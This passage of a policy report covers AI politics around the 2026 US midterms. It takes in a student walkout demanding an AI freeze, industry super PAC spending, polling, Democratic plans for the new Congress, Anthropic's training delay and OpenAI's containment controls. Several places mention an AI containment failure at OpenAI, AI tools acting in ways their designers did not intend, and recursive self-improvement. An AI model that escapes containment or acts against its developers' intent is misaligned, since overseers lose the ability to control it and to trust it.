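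The two men appeared together again on October 20, the day of the walkout, at a Detroit Economic Club lunch. *Mike Rogers, Abdul El-Sayed pitch competing economic visions* (Gibbons, 2026) describes the event as a break from personal attacks. *Rogers, El-Sayed outline differing approaches to tariffs and AI* (Solis, 2026) reports that both agreed AI could be dangerous without federal guardrails. This was a shift for Rogers from his earlier charge of "fearmongering".

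The walkout's best opportunity to enter a major campaign was in Michigan, which had a walkout site and where Senate nominees El-Sayed and Rogers both discussed AI in front of reporters that day. No report has turned up that either of them mentioned the students. Their final debate took place the following evening, and CBS News' *El-Sayed, Rogers touch on Michigan jobs, auto industry and education* (2026) leads with those three subjects.

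### Candidates who wanted rules without a pause

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking re-election in Georgia, which President Donald Trump had won, proposed inspections and diplomacy. At a rally in mid-September, he said that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation from Congress and lead the world toward an AI treaty (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). A treaty might eventually include a pause, but Ossoff did not ask American companies to pause during the negotiations. He could therefore attack Trump for calling the danger a hoax without defending a halt that China might not join.

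Other ambitious Democrats made a similar choice. In August, several possible presidential candidates had avoided taking a position on Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, as Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*. After the warnings of early September, Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Gavin Newsom of California moved from saying little to supporting regulation, but did not endorse a pause. Shapiro gave a speech on AI risk on September 17, and the next day Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches". Colvin reports that both also said there were limits to what a state could do.

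The most explicit opponent was House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had ruled out a moratorium in September and whose own seat was on the ballot. We found no Republican candidate who endorsed a pause, but at least one campaigned on AI safety. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked the AI industry's election spending and won his June race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

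Even Greg Casar, the House sponsor of the pause, told the AI newsletter Transformer in August that voters' main concern was whether AI would devastate their own or their children's economic future. He was promoting a bill to tax AI companies and pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, he was testing a message for 2028 as well as for the midterms. A pause would presumably protect some jobs for a while, but that is harder for a candidate to explain than a jobs program.

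### Alex Bores's defeat in New York

The most expensive fight over AI regulation took place before the general election, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

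Leading the Future, a network backed by AI investors and an OpenAI executive, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and its rival Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores. The counts probably differ because they include different committees, but in each the side that wanted more regulation spent more.

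Leading the Future defeated Bores, but he came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores argued afterward that the race had shown AI to be "at the forefront" of politics when people had thought it a minor issue. As the losing candidate, he had an interest in saying so, but the result is hard to read as a vote for lighter regulation because Lasher had promised safety too.

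Bores's race was not a vote on a pause either. He signed the state legislators' call for coordinated pacing only in September, after he had lost, and Irreplaceable did not exist when New York voted.

### The industry's money and its opponents

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, is another backer. Brockman's donations help explain why protesters in Washington accused OpenAI of buying senators.

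Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million, according to Sledge, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit in February, WYSU (2026) reported. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Searches found no figures for the Guardrails Alliance, another group on this side. They also found no sign that Public First campaigned for a pause. The network's best-known donor considers a pause undesirable, so the network was not an obvious source of help for candidates who wanted to stop AI development.

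Before the vote, Common Dreams reported a projection that Leading the Future would spend $200 million on the midterms. It spent much less than that on congressional races. AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Public First spent $15 million of that on Bores, so Leading the Future spent at most about $64 million, and probably less because Public First was active in other races too. White's analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), supports the tracker's total. It gives $250 million for the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and $170 million for cryptocurrency alone, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

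These totals may not include all of Leading the Future's activity. The network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and it finished the campaign with just over $20 million. Congressional races account for only part of the difference. Some money went to state politics, including a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. More than $30 million passed through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. A third group, Innovation Council Action, had pledged about $100 million, as Stan (2026) reported in July in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, but it is unclear how much of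 that it spent.

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then cut back. By October 29, when Sledge published his analysis, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Backing candidates who would win anyway can earn their goodwill, but it has little effect on who controls Congress.

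Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, one of the walkout's partner organizations, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI that might automate their jobs "and maybe kill us all". That opinion had built up over months, and the industry's early losses also came well before the walkout. Fortune wrote that AI and cryptocurrency companies "spent big and lost often" in the March primaries in Illinois.

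### What the advertisements were about

Leading the Future's advertisements tended not to reveal its interest in AI. Before the March primary in Texas, its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for the congressional candidate Chris Gober. It called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but did not explicitly mention AI, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober won the nomination. In New York, the network's advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir and that company's work for immigration authorities. This criticism suited a Democratic primary, although a Palantir co-founder was among the network's backers.

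Super PACs probably leave AI out of their ads because saying that AI companies want fewer rules would not persuade voters to elect a candidate. This makes the election results harder to interpret. If a commercial is about Trump or immigration, viewers' votes are weak evidence of what they think about AI, even if an AI investor paid for the commercial.

In South Carolina, by contrast, the AI industry's own spending brought AI into the Senate race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican, Darline Graham, the most the industry spent on any competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews could use the nickname without taking a position on AI development itself. In Michigan, the congressional candidate Will Lawrence also made opposition to data centers central to his general election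 campaign.

### Polls on the speed of AI

In the best poll from the weeks before the walkout, 64 percent of American adults said AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Associated Press and the research organization NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

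People who answered "too fast" to that question might be satisfied with very different remedies, such as the pacing that Amodei proposed, a licensing system or a ban. The 35 percent who thought the pace was right or too slow would probably oppose a freeze, which suggests that support for one was at most around two-thirds and very likely lower. This is only a rough guide, since a pollster who promised safety in return for a pause could find more support.

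Support was broader for government control in general. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that priority to technological innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report. The China figure is relevant because the main argument against a pause is that China would get ahead. But respondents did not have to choose between human control and beating China, as a pause would require.

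| What the AP-NORC poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
| Keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Competing with other countries such as China | Slightly under half extremely or very important |
| Trump's handling of AI | 67% disapprove, 31% approve |
| Which party would handle AI better | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |

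Searches found no poll from September to November that asked directly about a pause and had a published sample and result. The closest is a poll in a series on the 2028 election that Transformer published around December 1. Its headline, listed in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Where the candidates stand on AI*, is that voters want the next president to back an AI "slowdown". That word could mean anything from a few weeks' delay to a halt. It is therefore impossible to calculate how many supporters a politician would lose by moving from "regulate" to "slow down" and then to "pause". The available evidence suggests only that the general aim of controlling AI is more popular than any complaint about its speed, and a complete stop is unlikely to be more popular than either.

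Opinions about AI also didn't necessarily decide votes. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, according to a June report by Fortune (2026). AI had risen faster than any other issue, and the survey predates both the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so AI might have ranked considerably higher by November, though it started from a low position. The even split between the parties in the AP-NORC poll points to another difficulty for candidates who wanted to campaign on AI, because neither party had earned much trust on the subject.

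### Results on November 3

Andrews beat Graham in South Carolina. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans it had supported also lost. Searches turned up no confirmed result for El-Sayed's race in Michigan or Ossoff's in Georgia. Even a clear win for El-Sayed would be poor evidence of support for a pause, because he and Rogers were arguing about many other issues.

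Party probably explains more of these defeats than AI does. Republicans did badly overall, and the AP Voter Poll, a survey of midterm voters in all 50 states, found most of them exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing Republicans backed by AI money with similar Republicans who had no such backing, and no such analysis has turned up.

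Votes on data centers are better evidence because voters answered the question directly. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centers a major factor, and large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). CBS News adds that data centers were not the most crucial issue. A voter can name several major factors, so AI could still have been well down the list of priorities.

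David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the advocacy group Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) that these voters want a pause on AI itself and that the way to get one is to target the chips. The AP-NORC result gives some support to his view of what voters want, since people who think AI is moving too fast may well vote against data centers. But there are simpler reasons to vote against a data center. In a Politico poll that Transformer reported in August, nearly 60 percent of Americans believed that data centers raise electricity bills. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reported on activists against data centers in Wisconsin and Michigan, concluded that "AI populism is more about populism than about AI".

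AI was an issue in the midterms, mainly because of data centers. A pause was a minor issue, which El-Sayed raised more clearly than anyone else. There is no evidence that the October 20 protests changed either. The AI networks had already moved most of their money out of contested races, and Andrews's attack on Graham did not depend on the protests. Searches found no candidate who first endorsed a freeze in the last two weeks of the campaign, and none who was attacked by an opponent for marching with the protesters. Either would have been a sign of influence.

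The organizers may have expected this, since Irreplaceable's plan for candidates was aimed at the 2028 election. Humans in Control, a separate grassroots group that seeks an international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI, is also aiming at 2028 and scheduled its own national day of action for November 14, eleven days after the midterms (Humans in Control, 2026). Presidential primaries suit this strategy better than midterms because candidates spend months answering questions from small audiences in a few early states, where two dozen persistent volunteers can be hard to avoid.

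## What Congress, the White House and the companies did after the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, but the new members would not take their seats until January 2027. Until then, the Republican-controlled Congress could still meet in a lame-duck session. Most of the AI plans that Democrats announced in November were for the new Congress. The AI companies acted sooner. Anthropic postponed training its next model, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposed a pause.

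### AI in the lame-duck session

Congress had not ordered a pause by December 4. The last confirmed action on the Sanders–Casar bill was its introduction on September 23. For the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, it was the sponsors' request to congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September. Either bill may have gained cosponsors since then, which congress.gov would list. Any bill still unfinished when this Congress ends in January expires. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs, and could add an answer to the objection about China.

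On November 24, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the reactions of four senators. Sanders was still asking for a pause, writing that Congress must "pause advanced AI development NOW". Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress must step up, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year.

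Only Sanders asked for a halt, and he had held that position since the summer. Mills presents all four statements as reactions to the Axios report, so none of them is a direct response to the walkout. Schatz's complaint suggests that other lawmakers intended to wait for the new Congress.

The best-documented AI hearing of the session was about chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers had taken its high-powered AI chips to China, according to an Associated Press (AP) headline and summary in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast on December 3. Smuggling matters to the freeze debate because an American halt is riskier if Chinese developers can still get the best chips. But policing exports more strictly would not stop American companies from training AI models.

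The annual defense bill offered another route. Congress passes one every year, so members often attach measures that could not pass alone. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried in September to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The exemption could have made it easier for companies to slow down together, but it would not have required them to. After the election, Amodei asked Congress to add the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to the defense bill, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. All three aim to keep advanced chips or chipmaking equipment away from China. They might make a later American slowdown safer, but they would not require one.

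### Promises for the new Congress

Democrats planned many AI bills for January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story from the week of the election. The bills would protect consumers from rising electricity costs, require independent tests of advanced AI systems and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts was preparing bills on testing and liability. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wanted to combine proposals on the electricity costs, water use and secrecy of data centers in one bill, Broadband Breakfast reported in December.

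None of these plans would pause development. Even Casar, the House sponsor of the pause, was calling that week for AI executives to testify under oath. This was more realistic, because the majority party chairs the committees and can subpoena witnesses. A subpoena would also be harder to ignore than the letter that Zoe Lofgren of California, who hoped to chair the House Science Committee, and other senior Democrats had sent in October. The letter asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices and about AI tools that had acted in ways their designers did not intend.

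The pause gained one supporter in the Senate. Abdul El-Sayed, who had promised to "Pause Frontier AI Now", won his race in Michigan, AsiaOne reports. But the same story describes him only as a supporter of an independent agency to police AI companies. He could work on an agency for years without returning to the pause, so his first bills will be a better guide to his priorities than his platform.

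AI also became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a November 19 letter, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the two candidates, Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer of New York, for a "day-one plan" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted independent evaluators, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and perhaps a select committee. He also suggested that the next leader "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement". Such a ban could stop some of the work that worries people most while letting companies train models in other ways. Hickenlooper did not ask for a general pause. He cited the warnings of AI experts and the worries of young people, families and farmers, but not the walkout.

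Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint committee (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Former Texas congressman Beto O'Rourke (2026) says Van Hollen also argued for bans on recursive self-improvement. On December 1 the Democrats chose Schumer instead (Sivak 2026, *Schumer defeats Van Hollen in race for Senate Democratic leader*). CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) describes Van Hollen as the candidate of the party's left flank. The result matters for a pause bill because the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the floor, but senators had many reasons for their votes, so it was not a verdict on AI policy. Two days after the midterms, Schumer had named electricity costs from data centers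 as one of his priorities.

A freeze would also fall well short of the votes it needs. Hickenlooper thought Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 senators voted for a freeze, which is very unlikely, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to override a presidential veto. An override in the House would take about 290 of its 435 members. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expected, since a crisis could change votes and Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that must pass. That seems plausible for testing requirements, but a halt to an entire line of work would be much harder to attach.

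Technology shares still fell sharply on November 5, partly because traders feared the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted the industry's enormous spending would pay off.

### Trump's statements on guardrails

In September, President Donald Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 6 he promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. When he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, he said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements"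 needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

These remarks are consistent if by guardrails Trump means measures that delay the companies only a little. The White House had endorsed at least one such measure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had accepted in September. Such evaluators can watch a training run without delaying it.

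A national freeze would fail both of Trump's tests. It would let China catch up, violating the condition he set in early November, and it is about as robust as regulation can be. A joint freeze with China would pass the first test, and after Shenzhen it was at least conceivable that the two governments would discuss some limits. But Trump was not preparing foreign leaders for a halt when he rejected robust regulation in front of them. A freeze before January 2029 would therefore require changing Trump's mind or finding enough Republican votes to override his veto.

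None of the quoted remarks mentions the walkout or protesters. The election or the coming meeting with Xi may have contributed to the softer tone in early November, but Trump did not explain the change in tone.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Amodei announced several steps that would slow Anthropic down. The largest was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

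Anthropic had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard than it could meet at the time. It wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to any safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September, by contrast, followed a containment failure.

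Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company can still use new models internally, but under the third step, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and saw it as a small step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

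Amodei did not mention protests or public pressure when he explained the delay. His broader account of how companies become more responsible emphasizes recruitment. He wrote that when candidates choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell its rivals so, the rivals become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media can apply similar pressure. Protesters might conceivably add to this pressure by making graduates reluctant to join a company, but Amodei did not make that connection.

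Amodei also repeated his opposition to a pause, partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic stopped believing that, "we would stop". This promise applies whatever competitors do, unlike the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race had demanded. But it depends on Anthropic's judgment of its own work, and Amodei named no test result that would change that judgment.

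Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough. Anthropic's strategy works best if the company leads the industry, because other companies then have more reason to copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. If those practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the strategy speeds up the race without making AI safe enough.

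Amodei asked for more from Congress than he had in September, when he mainly wanted governments to require inspection. He now proposed a defined administrative process through which the government could block both commercial releases and internal training when a model presented an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model and submit the model for testing. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capabilities research, and an agency could extend that period. Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that most state rules could exceed, although the industry had spent heavily that election year to override state AI laws. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed the federal law.

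A legal power to stop a training run could be useful to the protesters. But under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep building unless an agency stopped a particular model, whereas a freeze would make all of them wait until the rules were in place.

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland reported on December 1. That is roughly 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length.

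The group used its forecasting model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and assumed that Anthropic would delay the pretraining run but continue its other research and development. The three-day estimate is a median across a wide range of possible futures, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The continued research probably explains most of the gap between six weeks and three days. Researchers can spend the six weeks testing better training methods on smaller models, so by January they may be able to train a better model than they could have in November.

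Using the same method, the group predicts that the 14-day wait would slow AI progress more than the training delay, presumably because the wait applies again to each new model, just when it would begin to help build the next one. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For these longer delays, the group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

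A delay of a few days may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks well. The estimate covers only how much the training pause delays dangerous AI. It leaves out any improvement in the next model's safety or in protecting its weights from theft. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This could slow the company's progress more than starting one training run late.

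Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of it. But if the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic will lose only days of progress and very little of its lead. That estimate weakens both the claim that the delay was a great sacrifice and the fear that a short delay would let China win the race.

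Lifland doubts that an agency could reliably judge which models present an unacceptable risk, because no one can yet measure such risks well. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. It still supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

### OpenAI's controls and the Paris Call

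In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also published in November, OpenAI described how it could stop its own work. A central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

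These measures address the containment failure in September, which explains them better than a protest by two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. They make it easier for the company to stop, as any freeze would require, but they don't commit it to stopping at a particular level of capability.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company can honor it while training models as fast as it likes. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, two of the largest developers. Nothing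 known about the call's origins connects it with the American walkout.

### Compared with the walkout's demand

The table compares the companies' steps, and the law Amodei proposed, with the demand of October 20.

| | Who decides | What stops | For how long | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze AI Now | The public and Congress | AI development | Until they have set rules | Not specified |
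| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's release pause | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's controls | OpenAI | A particular job, or a model's move to wider use | Until OpenAI allows it to continue | OpenAI |
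| Paris Call | The signers | Nothing | No period set | Nobody |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress and a federal agency | Models with unacceptable risk, and early use of new models in research | 60 to 90 days at first for the research wait | The agency |

The voluntary steps fell furthest short of the protesters' demands about who should make decisions on AI. Irreplaceable wanted to take those decisions away from chief executives, who were still making them in November. The steps also didn't meet the looser condition in *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, the MIT invitation, which asked for a plan covering public oversight and shared benefits as well as safety. According to KQED, participants in the walkout wanted Congress to regulate AI, which it had not done.

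Anthropic's 14-day wait could become enforceable without a new federal law. Amodei hopes to formalize the company's steps over time. If Anthropic wrote the wait into its safety framework under SB 53, California could fine it for failing to comply, at least until the company revised the framework.

### What the organizers did next

A news search found no statement by Irreplaceable assessing the response to its walkout, and no later action by the group. Either would more likely appear on its social media accounts or in its emails to supporters.

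Humans in Control, one of the protest partners, had scheduled a day of action for November 14, but it is unclear how many people took part. David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, another partner, made an argument about data centers after the election. He was optimistic about the public but did not assess how officials or companies had treated the protesters.

O'Rourke, who was not among the listed partners, was more critical of the Democrats' new leadership. On December 3 he wrote that Schumer had so far failed to respond to AI with the urgency the crisis demanded, and that voters would have to push their elected leaders to act. He wanted to use the political power behind the November 3 results, and did not mention the walkout.

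Journalists had at least come to associate Irreplaceable with the subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), an AP story from December 4, lists Irreplaceable and its director, Phil Aroneanu, among its topic tags, alongside Sanders, Amodei and Sam Altman. The story is about what Democrats will do with their majorities in 2027, when Irreplaceable plans to develop its own federal agenda.
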